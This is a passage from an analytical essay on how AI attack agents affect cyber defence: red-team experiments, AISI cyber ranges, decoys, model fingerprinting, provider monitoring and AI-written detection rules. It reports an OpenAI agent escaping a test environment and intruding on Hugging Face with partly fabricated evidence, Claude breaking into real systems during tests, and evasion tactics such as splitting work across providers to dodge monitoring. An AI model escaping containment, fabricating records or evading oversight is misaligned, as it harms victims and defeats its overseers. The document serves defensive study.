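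Waiting, though, gives up the speed that made the agent valuable and leaves defenders more time to notice something else. Cheaper AI doesn't reduce either disadvantage, because neither comes from the cost of labor. A spy who expects to stay in a network for a year can easily wait a few days, but a criminal who wants to encrypt a company's files before anyone reacts may not be able to. Timing is therefore likely to be a more durable indicator against criminals in a hurry than against patient spies.

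Timing is a more useful signal to defenders during an intrusion than before one. ReliaQuest saw attackers create 30 to 40 phishing domains at the same time, according to SecurityBrief UK, and a defender who spots one could look for the rest. But attackers who plan ahead can register the domains over several weeks without slowing the campaign. ReliaQuest and Anthropic describe these patterns but don't report how often a rule based on them catches attackers or how many false positives it raises.

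### Agents against AI defenders

Experiments can record what incident reports leave out, including failed attacks. The experiment by Balassone and colleagues, in which agents imitated five state-linked groups, comes closest to testing behavior because the agents faced active opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all 20 runs, and the defender was either the same model or a much smaller one. The defender had half an hour to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

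| | Enterprise network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker compromised the network | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Machines taken in each run | 2 to 12 | None, except 2 in one run |
| Techniques used in each run | 16 to 41 | 3 to 24 |
| Time until defenders noticed | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 10 to 90 minutes |
| Defenders never noticed | 3 runs | 1 run |

(Three runs on the military network have no usable detection time.)

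The imitations were incomplete, despite the 55 to 80 percent match with the groups' profiles. Across all the runs, the agents used only 4 to 34 percent of the profiled techniques that the networks allowed. They never used custom malware, encrypted their communications or covered their tracks, although several of the real groups are known for such precautions.

According to Balassone and colleagues, every run began with the same three techniques: scanning the network, looking for available services and guessing passwords. Scanning and guessing are noisy, and they alerted the defenders most often. If real attackers' agents are equally uniform, AI could make behavioral detection easier at this stage, since one small set of rules would catch every agent's early moves. However, all the attackers used the same model and agent software, and the researchers note that either could explain the uniformity.

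The agents were sometimes quiet. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, they took over the defenders' program for managing computers and sent commands through it. This form of living off the land is especially awkward for defenders because they trust the channel that carries the commands. None of the groups' profiles included this technique. The agents found it because the program was available on the network, which shows that an agent can adopt a suitable behavior without anyone describing it in advance.

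Early detection did not reliably stop the attackers. In the run with the fastest detection, after eight minutes, the attacker went on to take 12 machines, the most in the experiment. Changing the passwords on security tools before the attack helped more. The military network's internal barriers also helped by keeping attackers from moving beyond the outer machines.

The runs give some indication of what an agent does when its usual route is blocked. On the military network, the attackers ran out of options and repeated the same scans, and some made more than 80,000 password guesses. On the enterprise network, agents imitating two of the groups took over only three and two machines when the stronger defender had changed the domain's passwords in advance, compared with six and ten against the weaker defender. Opus 4.6 apparently had trouble finding alternatives.

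That evidence is suggestive at best, because the two defenders differed in more than their handling of passwords and the researchers ran each combination of group, network and defender only once. The agents also had less than six hours. In earlier work, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military network fully, compared with four for the enterprise network. Some agents might therefore have failed even with nobody defending, although Balassone and colleagues argue that the repetitive scanning began well before the end.

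The earlier *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On an undefended simulated company network of 30 machines, attackers captured 20 of the 30 "flags" (pieces of data that prove an attacker got in), the first after 22 minutes. AI defenders reduced the attackers' success by widely varying amounts. This comparison isolates the effect of having a defender, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to replace a particular technique that the defender had blocked.

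Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company in Singapore, tested more models and released the results in August 2026. All ten frontier models it tested broke into its test system, which Ensign called a trivial task. At least half then struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems. Few of the accounts Anthropic banned had used Claude for that part of an attack. Attackers may have kept that work for themselves because the models weren't reliable enough. If so, newer models could quickly change how attackers behave.

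### From undefended to hardened networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to see whether AI agents can complete a whole attack. An early range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, the attacker in Balassone and colleagues' experiment, came second, completing 16 steps on average.

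AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains why such results are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended networks. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alert. The ranges measured whether a model could find and follow a known route. The results don't show whether a behavioral rule would have caught the model, or whether the model could then have switched to another behavior.

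AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on these early ranges. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power a model used during an attack, with no sign of leveling off. So if ten times the computing power takes an agent five steps further, the next five steps take ten times as much again. Long attacks could therefore remain expensive for any given model, and savings would come mostly from better models.

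Better models arrived within months. By May 2026, one had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI then moved on to harder ranges.

The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network is divided into three separate parts and has automated protection on its machines. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. The agent starts without any login credentials and has to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's top administrator.

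AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run that finished. The figures below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
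| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

When the Astra models met obstacles, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, whereas Opus 4.6 had repeated its scans. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior on its earlier ranges. It matters more to the flattening argument than the success rate does, because an attacker who has lost a technique needs this ability to work out another.

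Help Net Security writes that the models devised new techniques. That could mean anything from a new script to a method missing from ATT&CK, and the difference matters for the pyramid. Stealing an administrator's scrambled password is a well-known form of credential theft, and some rules for detecting it might have worked however inventive the agents were. Still, a model that can navigate an unfamiliar network on its own for $168 has made much skilled work very cheap.

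AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The simulated network was small, had no cloud services and lacked some recent patches. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test didn't show whether they could have broken in from outside.

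Zero Energy is hardened but only partly defended. The models dealt with automated protection, but there was no security team, and no person or AI investigated their activity or changed anything to stop them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

A team would have had time to act in most runs if it had noticed the attack early. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took over 15 hours. But the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Diario TI also reports Haigh's view that such attacks would be detectable, but defenders would still have to react in time. If the first alert had come after an hour and the team had needed another six hours to isolate the affected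 machines, it would have stopped the median attack but not the fastest one.

### The missing experiment

Each of these studies has part of what is needed to test the flattening argument. Balassone and colleagues included live defenders in their study, AISI measured time and cost on a hardened network, and Anthropic and Talos documented what real attackers did. None of them measured the cost of replacing a blocked technique.

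The studies here also lack a comparison with people working without AI, except for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. RAND, a research organization, gave half its participants AI tools and had the other half work without them. For complete attacks, it generally found no statistically significant benefit from AI at any skill level. The finding is out of date because the models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are much weaker than today's. The method is still useful because it can separate what AI adds from what a skilled person could do without it.

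In the missing experiment, researchers would block a technique and measure how hard it is to switch to another, with and without AI. Participants would first reach a goal on a realistic network, such as keeping access to a server after it restarts. Defenders would then deploy a rule that covers every known implementation of the technique each participant had used, and would cut off anyone who triggered it. The researchers would record how many hours, tokens and dollars each participant needed to reach the same goal again without being caught.

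They would have to do the same for a blocked domain and a blocked tool, because flattening means that the ratio between replacement times at different layers falls. Suppose that without AI, participants take half an hour to replace a domain and 60 hours to replace a technique, a ratio of 120. If AI reduces these times to ten minutes and six hours, the ratio falls to 36, and the gradient has flattened. If AI reduces them to ten minutes and 20 hours, both replacements are three times faster, but the ratio is still 120.

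The experiment should also count failed attempts. If an agent finds a substitute in two hours but triggers five alerts on the way, a real attacker might have lost access to the network and revealed the new technique. The researchers could report the effort needed for the first success separately from the effort needed for an undetected success, which is closer to what the pyramid describes.

The choice of network could decide the result. Even a mediocre agent might switch methods within minutes if the network offers a dozen ways to keep access to a server. With only one way available, participants would fail with or without AI, and the experiment could not measure what AI saves. The researchers would therefore need to use several networks, confirm beforehand that each has at least one working substitute, and keep those substitutes secret from the participants.

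## Traces that AI labor adds

An attacker who hands an intrusion to an AI agent may leave traces that a human intruder would not. The agent may take bait that a person would avoid, or write in a style that every copy of the same model shares. It may make thousands of failed attempts, and the company that runs the model may have a record of its work. As in the rest of the pyramid, the usefulness of these new indicators depends on what an attacker must give up to remove them.

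### Decoys

A decoy is a fake credential, file or machine that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Defenders often call decoy machines honeypots and decoy files or credentials canaries. Even unused network addresses can serve as a decoy. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, an interview with Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, suggests routing unused internal addresses to one place and investigating any scan that reaches them.

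Horizon3, which sells AI-run security testing, published a study in June 2026 of how readily AI models fall for traps, summarized in its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). Prinos, Brush and Denton gave 21 models from ten providers 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs, and asked which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models chose to attack the traps 78.5 percent of the time. In an earlier study that used the same framework, 47 people did so 37 percent of the time.

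The rate ranged from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 percent for four models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Recognizing a trap made little difference, since models that voiced suspicion of a trap in their reasoning still attacked it 73 percent of the time.

Horizon3's figures give some reason to doubt its conclusion that more capable models are no better at resisting bait. The rate at which Claude Opus took the bait fell from 92 percent in version 4.6 to 77 percent in 4.7 and 73 percent in 4.8, and GPT's rate fell from 82 percent in version 5.4 to 72 percent in 5.5. Kimi showed the opposite trend, with K2.5 taking the bait 92 percent of the time.

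The models also marked 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 percent for people, but the models may simply have marked more of everything, which carries no penalty in a questionnaire. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt, without tools or memory, and that the test covered only reconnaissance. Horizon3 also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive told The Straits Times that well-placed deception and a quick response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete", though he conceded that a capable attacker may still recognize a decoy.

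Tests with working agents support the main finding. Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran 951 attacks with ten models against a test account in Amazon's cloud. *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries* (Brucato, 2026) reports that the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. In 95.9 percent of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy raised the alarm first, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

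Most security teams can't respond within eight minutes, but software can. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a decoy's alerts went to a system that cuts off whoever triggers them. The system refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the start of the decoy login and allowed all 100 of a legitimate user's requests.

Decoys have to be where the agent will look. When a real key was within reach, Ghifiardi's agent took it and ignored every decoy nearby. Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been, and a second agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions. But removing the real key had already stopped the theft in all 20 sessions of a separate test, so the decoy helped detect the attacker but prevented nothing more. Both agents used small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Horizon3 found that decoys reduced people's attacks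 on real weaknesses by 22 percent but had no statistically significant effect on the models' attacks.

Decoys produce almost no false positives as long as only intruders touch them, but an organization's own AI agents may touch them too. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but instead used a decoy key that appeared to have leaked, and the system cut the agent off. Organizations that use many agents of their own should expect some of them to use decoys.

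### What caution costs the attacker

An attacker can warn an agent about decoys by adding a line to its instructions. This takes almost no labor, but a wary agent may also avoid real opportunities. Brucato reports that telling a model there might be decoys can greatly reduce full compromises. hrbrmstr notes that this conflicts with Horizon3's results, in which suspicion hardly changed what models did, and that nobody has explained the difference.

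Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested how defenders could exploit attacking agents' wariness of decoys. The company planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only two of 40 with it.

Specific knowledge of decoys hinders an attacker much less than general wariness does. Most tests of decoys use attackers that know nothing about them. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky's *Cloak, Honey, Trap* reported complete success in protecting 11 practice machines against such agents. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis's *Rouxii* (2026) gave agents information about the known signs of several open-source honeypots. The share of honeypots the agents identified rose from 19 to 97 percent, and they mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7 percent of the time.

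An attacker gives up almost nothing by using that information, but it covers only decoys with published signs. A honeypot that thousands of organizations install unchanged is easy to avoid, much as a known hash is easy to replace. A fake password made for one company, in the same format as its real passwords, has no published signs to look for.

More capable models also do better against decoys they haven't seen before. In Tracebit's October tests, agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs against ordinary decoys, but in only 13 of 70 when the company added nine kinds of trap designed to mislead them. Eight of the 13 successes came from ten runs with OpenAI's Astra. The traps increased Astra's average time from nine to 81 minutes and its cost from $5.55 to $21.77, which is still very cheap for an intrusion. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has little reason to exaggerate when it says it finds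 more capable models harder to deceive and expects its research to end up in their training data.

### Habits that copies of a model share

Many attackers use the same few models, so unrelated attacks may resemble one another, as the opening moves did in Balassone and colleagues' experiment.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model behind an attack can be identified from what it does on a honeypot. The researchers' fake services offered valuable credentials, but an agent first had to name its model and write short texts, such as an explanation for a change to the system. On two of these services, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of runs, mostly because agents gave their model's real name. Using writing style alone, they were right in 45 percent of runs on one service and 54 percent on the other, compared with about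 7 percent by guessing. A separate trap identified which of four harnesses, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, an agent was using in 92 percent of runs.

An attacker can remove the easiest clue to an agent's identity, its declared name, just by telling it to lie. When the researchers tested this with six models, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent, but the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 percent.

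The style is still of limited use for detection. Any visitor to a honeypot is already suspicious, so Pasquini and colleagues only had to work out which model was visiting. On a working network, the organization's own agents may use the same model as the attacker's, so recognizing the model would not tell them apart. The traces are more useful for attribution, but they only identify a product that anyone can rent.

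An attacker can also get rid of one model's habits by switching to another, which usually means changing a setting. The attacker loses some capability if the second model is weaker. Even without a switch, habits can change whenever a developer releases a new version. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks.

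A weakness that attackers' agents share is more useful to defenders than a shared style. Tracebit's first traps for agents contained short texts meant to trigger a model's safety restrictions so that it would stop the attack. A text that stops one agent should stop any other that uses the same model with the same restrictions. To avoid this, an attacker needs a model without those restrictions or a harness that keeps such text from triggering them.

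### Volume and speed

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how noisy an agent can be. The intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test environment. According to SANS, a security training organization, the agent ran for about four days without a human, didn't pause between phases, kept going after failed attempts, and left evidence that was partly made up.

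This much activity is easy to notice but hard to interpret. According to Tracebit, investigators had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes, and its failed attempts obscured the route that worked. Tracebit, which sells decoys, argues that an alert from one would have stood out. Cisco Talos likewise argues that AI-driven attacks are easy to trick because they often favor speed over stealth.

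Attackers can slow their agents down, and waiting costs less than it used to because an idle agent costs next to nothing. A human team that waits on one network has to find other work or lose the time. If an attacker runs 100 intrusions at once and stretches each from one day to ten, it still finishes ten a day on average, so only an attacker in a hurry loses much by waiting. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to pursue thousands of targets at once and to keep their activity below the thresholds that trigger alerts.

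An attacker gives up more by making fewer attempts than by spreading them out. An agent that gets in on its thousandth try will usually fail if limited to ten. The attacker then has to accept fewer victims or use a model that needs fewer tries, and the second option gets easier as models improve.

### What model providers can see

A company that hosts a model can see the attacker's prompts and the agent's replies, often across several victims. This record exists no matter how well the attacker hides on the victim's network. Anthropic used such records to discover GTG-1002's campaign.

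Providers can also search old records. Anthropic did so after discovering that Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests in which it was told it was in a simulation. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found four incidents in total and notified those affected. The earliest compromise dated from April 2026, and Sophos says the timeline leaves room for improvement. These records also came from Anthropic's own tests, in which nobody was trying to hide the activity from the company.

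An attacker can hide a plan by dividing the work among providers, so that each sees only part of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1. They also cite an experiment with older models in which splitting malicious coding tasks between two models succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the models on their own. Dividing the work takes some extra labor, but it can make the attack more effective and harder to detect. Providers could reconstruct part of the plan by sharing alerts, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format and an international exchange for this.

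When an attacker runs a downloadable model on private hardware, the provider sees none of the activity. The attacker then has to supply the computing power and may have to accept a weaker model, though the gap in capability is shrinking. In April 2026, GLM-5.1 outscored Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

An attacker who switches to a downloadable model may, for now, become easier to deceive. With all of Tracebit's traps in place, no run with Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek reached an objective, and only two of ten with GLM did. All four come from developers that publish downloadable models. Limited capability probably explains the failures, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is not downloadable, also failed every time.

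Malware that queries a model while it runs leaves one more trace, its connection to the model. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) notes that defenders can block network calls to a remote model. Malware could instead use a model already installed on the victim's computer, but the attacker can't choose which model is there, and it may refuse the malware's requests.

### How long these traces will last

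Most of these traces look like a temporary weakness because they come from limits of the AI itself, such as an agent's gullibility, its need for thousands of attempts and its dependence on a hosted model. Attackers who avoid these traces today give up some capability, but they will give up less as models improve, without any extra work. Techniques, by contrast, are hard to change partly because the target's systems limit the alternatives, and better AI can't remove those limits.

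Decoys are the exception, because they also exploit the attacker's ignorance of the network. If two passwords look equally genuine, even a perfect reasoner may have to try one to learn which is real. If an agent meets five decoys and has an independent 20 percent chance of taking each, it will take at least one 67 percent of the time. The chances won't be independent if all five decoys have the same flaw, since an agent that spots one will probably spot the rest.

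Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because it loses value each time defenders use a trick and it becomes public. They built a system in which AI designs new traps, tests them on attacking agents and revises them. Defenders who keep replacing their decoys could make AI-driven attacks risky for a long time, but the protection would depend on that continuing work rather than on a lasting flaw in the agents.

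## How AI changes the work of detection

Decoys protect a network only while defenders keep replacing them, and detection rules also need continual work. The reply to the flattening argument is that this work takes little effort with AI. A new rule usually starts as a threat report. An engineer works out the attacker's behavior, drafts a rule, tests it on past data, gets it approved and rolls it out. Someone then has to sort the rule's alerts and respond to the real ones. AI already does much of the reading and drafting, but the evidence that it can do the later steps is weaker.

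### Reading the report and extracting the behavior

According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, a senior engineer typically needs two to ten working days to turn one good report into tuned detections, so most reports never become detections. Microsoft says the analysis alone can take days or weeks. Neither gives a source for its figure.

Low-level indicators are easy to extract. One report in the GraphRAG study, on the Russian state group APT28, lists six server addresses, four domains and several file hashes, and simple software can copy those into a blocklist. Behavior is harder to extract because the engineer has to piece it together from different parts of the report. The study's example of a behavioral detection looks for Outlook starting a Windows scripting program, which starts PowerShell, after which the machine makes an encrypted connection within 30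 seconds.

Microsoft has automated much of this step. A model picks out possible techniques and matches them to ATT&CK one at a time. The system then searches the existing rules for similar ones, and a model judges whether they already cover the technique. Microsoft found the techniques comparable to those that security experts pick out, but it gives no scores and warns that a model's results can vary from one run to the next. It also says that a match between descriptions doesn't guarantee that a rule works, so people still have to test the rule.

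The GraphRAG study cites another system that labeled ATT&CK techniques with 94 percent accuracy across a set of 202. It also cites a 2025 comparison of many methods under the same conditions. Older language-processing methods sometimes beat generative models in that comparison, and all the methods seemed to reach the same limit on performance, though newer models may have passed it.

### Detection plans graded by pyramid layer

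The GraphRAG study is unusual in examining where on the pyramid AI-written detections fall. It compares ways of selecting material from a report for a model to use. Plain retrieval picks the eight passages most similar to the question. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system, first maps the people, malware and infrastructure in the report and the relationships among them. It then searches that map either locally, starting from the most relevant items, or globally, using summaries of clusters of related items.

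One small open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote all the detection plans from the same instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, an even smaller model trained on cybersecurity text, graded them out of 100, with 40 points for resilience based on the pyramid. For the APT28 report, the researchers also counted how many detections would still work if the attacker replaced every address, domain and hash.

| Retrieval | Detections | Still working after replacement | Resilience (of 40) | Total (of 100) |
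|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local | 6 | 6 (100%) | 33 | 80 |
| GraphRAG, global | 8 | 8 (100%) | 30 | 79 |
| Plain | 14 | 4 (29%) | 31 | 78 |

The AI judge's scores barely reflected the difference in the third column. Its instructions capped two of the ten scores at 3 out of 10 for any plan in which fewer than 30 percent of detections survived. The plain plan fell below that threshold, but the judge gave it 8 and 9 on those two scores. With the caps applied, the plan's total would have been 67 instead of 78. The judge also made arithmetic errors, which the researchers corrected with code, and three of its evaluations were unreadable.

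The totals are also too noisy to support a comparison this close. The local GraphRAG plan for APT28 scored 80 here, but plans made the same way from the same report scored 71 and 43 in other runs. Plain retrieval's best score was higher than GraphRAG's for five of the nine reports in the study and lower for the other four.

The survival counts don't depend on the judge's scores, but they are hard to reconcile with other figures in the study. The researchers report that 45 percent of the plain plan's detections were in the three lowest layers. That leaves about eight of its 14 detections in higher layers, twice as many as the four that survived.

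The wording of the prompt made the biggest difference. With a generic prompt, the three APT28 plans scored 6, 24 and 23. A stricter prompt required each detection to include a pyramid layer, a runnable query and a way to handle false positives, and raised the scores to 80, 79 and 78. The judge was also told to reward these things, so the plans may have improved less than their scores.

Even a perfect survival rate would show only that a plan doesn't depend on the pyramid's three lowest layers. The chain that begins with Outlook is supposed to be a top-layer detection, but the full version also requires a specific port number and fingerprint of the encrypted connection. An attacker could change either without changing technique. The researchers didn't run the queries on any logs, so the study doesn't show whether the plans would have caught APT28.

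### Writing rules and running them on logs

Many evaluations of AI-written rules check only whether the rule is valid and matches its source. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026), for example, checks whether its system's Sigma rules have correct syntax and reflect the behavior in the original report. But a valid rule can still detect poorly. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) found that several general-purpose models wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic.

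Davaslioglu and Kompella's system is a small model trained on examples from 3,635 Sigma rules. It scored 8.17 for overall quality, compared with 7.88 for the best general-purpose model they tested and 4.61 for the same small model without that training. It can run on an organization's own computers, which helps defenders who can't send their data to an outside service. However, each prompt included field names and sample values from the rule the model was supposed to write, so the test left out some of the hardest work.

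In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested AI-written detection rules against logs of attacks they had carried out on Linux machines, container clusters and cloud services in an isolated environment. The models had to find the relevant threat report, explore the logs, and write a Sigma rule and a working query. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model configurations tested on 50 tasks, with 0.637 out of 1.

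About a third of that score is for intermediate steps such as finding the right report. Opus 4.6 earned 57 percent of the points for the quality of the detection itself. The average score across all models was 0.585 on Linux but 0.282 on cloud attacks, which had several steps and left traces in different logs. Defenders need rules that combine such traces to detect techniques that look harmless on their own. All the models are now several versions old, and current ones would probably do better.

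Drafting a rule this way would cost only around $4 at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. That estimate is based on Opus 4.6, which used about 470,000 tokens per task, nearly all of them for reading. The benchmark doesn't include tuning the rules with the people who handle the alerts, which is part of an engineer's two to ten days.

The logs covered only one to three days, so the results give little indication of how many false positives a rule would cause in a large company. The scoring also rewards a query for finding the recorded attack, whether or not it would find a variation. In one task, the model has to detect scheduled tasks that an attacker creates with the Linux command "at". A rule that matches only that command could score well even though it falls far short of a spanning set for scheduled tasks. AI could therefore produce large numbers of brittle rules that do well on benchmarks.

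### Testing, approval and rollout

The next step is to run the draft rule on the organization's own past logs. If the logs exist, this takes little work and shows how often the rule would have flagged ordinary activity. The test is much less useful for estimating how many attacks the rule would miss, because most organizations have few recorded attacks to test against.

Simulated attacks can fill that gap, and AI can help create them. To build *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) took 129 patterns from Amazon's past security incidents and replayed them in test environments. A model then varied details such as names, regions and timing, and sometimes substituted another technique. Engineers rejected about 15 percent of the variations because they were unrealistic or left too little evidence, leaving 794 test cases. The researchers used the cases to test AI investigators, but defenders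 could test detection rules the same way.

AI can't test a rule on logs that nobody collected. Davaslioglu and Kompella therefore have an analyst check each draft rule against the data the organization has, run it on past logs and tune its exclusions before review.

UltraViolet Cyber, a security company, divides the work similarly. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) reports that the company's software finds gaps in a customer's rules in under 30 minutes, a job that can take weeks by hand. Its engineers then review, test and approve every recommended detection. The announcement gives no figure for how long that takes, but it could easily take longer than the analysis.

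Rules can also fail after they are deployed without anyone noticing. The security company Conifers assessed 14,652 detections in use by its customers and found that, in the average organization, 47 percent needed attention, according to Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026). The organizations' dashboards still showed all of these rules as deployed. Some had logical errors or searched the wrong data, and some relied on logs that had stopped arriving. Others duplicated another rule or raised so many false alerts that analysts ignored them.

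This kind of upkeep suits AI because it is tedious and never ends. An agent could run a harmless test attack every night and investigate any rule that failed to trigger. It could do less about rules built into a vendor's product, which customers usually can't see or edit. If one of those rules is too noisy, customers can only put up with the alerts or turn the rule off and accept a blind spot.

### How much behavior existing rules cover

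Drafting rules faster helps most where current rules leave large gaps, but estimates of those gaps vary. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports on a study by the security company CardinalOps, which examined more than 13,000 rules and found that SIEMs covered 21 percent of techniques. (A SIEM is the central system that collects an organization's logs and runs rules on them.) Conifers found 64 percent coverage, at least partly because it counted only techniques relevant to each organization and took account of the organization's other security tools. Both companies sell help with such gaps.

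These percentages count each technique as either covered or not, so they don't show how thoroughly it is covered. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found the same weakness in the labels of 144 Sigma rules. Suppose an organization wants to cover 100 techniques, each with eight known implementations. If AI writes one rule per technique and each rule detects only one implementation, the organization covers 100 percent of the techniques but 12.5 percent of the implementations.

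The Center has automated the more demanding measurement. Feffer describes a calculator that reads Sigma rules and works out which known implementations they detect, how hard their signals are to evade, and how well those signals separate malicious from harmless activity. Defenders could score an AI's work on the same three measures, so that adding another narrow rule would raise the score very little.

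### Automatic blocking of low-level indicators

At the lowest layers of the pyramid, software can do almost all the detection work. Virtualization Review gives the example of Microsoft's TITAN, which uses machine learning to identify malicious indicators and sends them to every system that runs Defender XDR, Microsoft's combined detection and response product. Virtualization Review estimates that about 560,000 new malicious files appear every day, far too many for analysts to label by hand.

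Automatic blocking preserves some of the value of indicators that attackers change quickly. In the earlier example of a phishing domain active for 40 hours, adding the domain to a blocklist after ten minutes instead of four hours would raise coverage from 90 percent of its life to more than 99 percent. Faster blocking still wouldn't help people who visited in the first ten minutes, or an organization targeted with a domain nobody else had seen.

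Virtualization Review doesn't report how quickly TITAN works or how often it blocks something harmless. Mistaken blocks matter a great deal because one can reach every customer at once. Hashes are precise enough to make this risk acceptable, but behaviors usually aren't, so behavioral rules tend to raise an alert for someone to judge.

### Why triage matters most for behavioral rules

Triage means sorting alerts into those worth pursuing and those to dismiss. Behavioral rules depend on it because even an accurate rule can produce far more false alerts than true ones. In an invented example, an organization records a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its rule catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, which produces about 1,000 false alerts a day and only ten true ones. At ten minutes per alert, triage would take about 168 hours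 of work a day, enough to occupy 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

Now suppose AI dismisses 99 percent of the false alerts and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. About ten false alerts and nine true ones remain, so nearly half of the alerts analysts see are real, and reviewing them all takes just over three hours. But AI also dismisses a real attack about every other day, while the rule itself misses only one every ten days.

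AI does little to improve detection by hash. If a hash rule wrongly flagged one event in 100 million, it would raise a false alert about once every three months, with or without AI.

Good AI triage could make detections at the top of the pyramid more valuable. If AI can handle the extra alerts from a broad rule, defenders can leave out exclusions that attackers could otherwise exploit. An attacker could then no longer evade the rule by choosing an excluded filename, but may still be able to make the activity look harmless to the AI.

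### How well AI sorts alerts

How an AI agent investigates alerts can greatly affect how many attack alerts it misses. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents saw one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs. Five common agent designs, all using the same model, missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts.

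The agents often took an unsuccessful search as a sign that nothing was wrong. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts for which their searches returned no records. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and passed on 18.4 percent of all alerts. By the published scores, it passed on about 230 alerts, of which about 12 were harmless.

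This result is less impressive than it looks, because the alerts were unusually easy to separate. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that passed on all alerts from those two rules and no others would have beaten AIDA, missing 2.2 percent of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms. The agents didn't know this in advance, so the comparison between designs is still informative. But the test hardly covers the difficult case, a behavioral rule that both intruders and administrators trigger.

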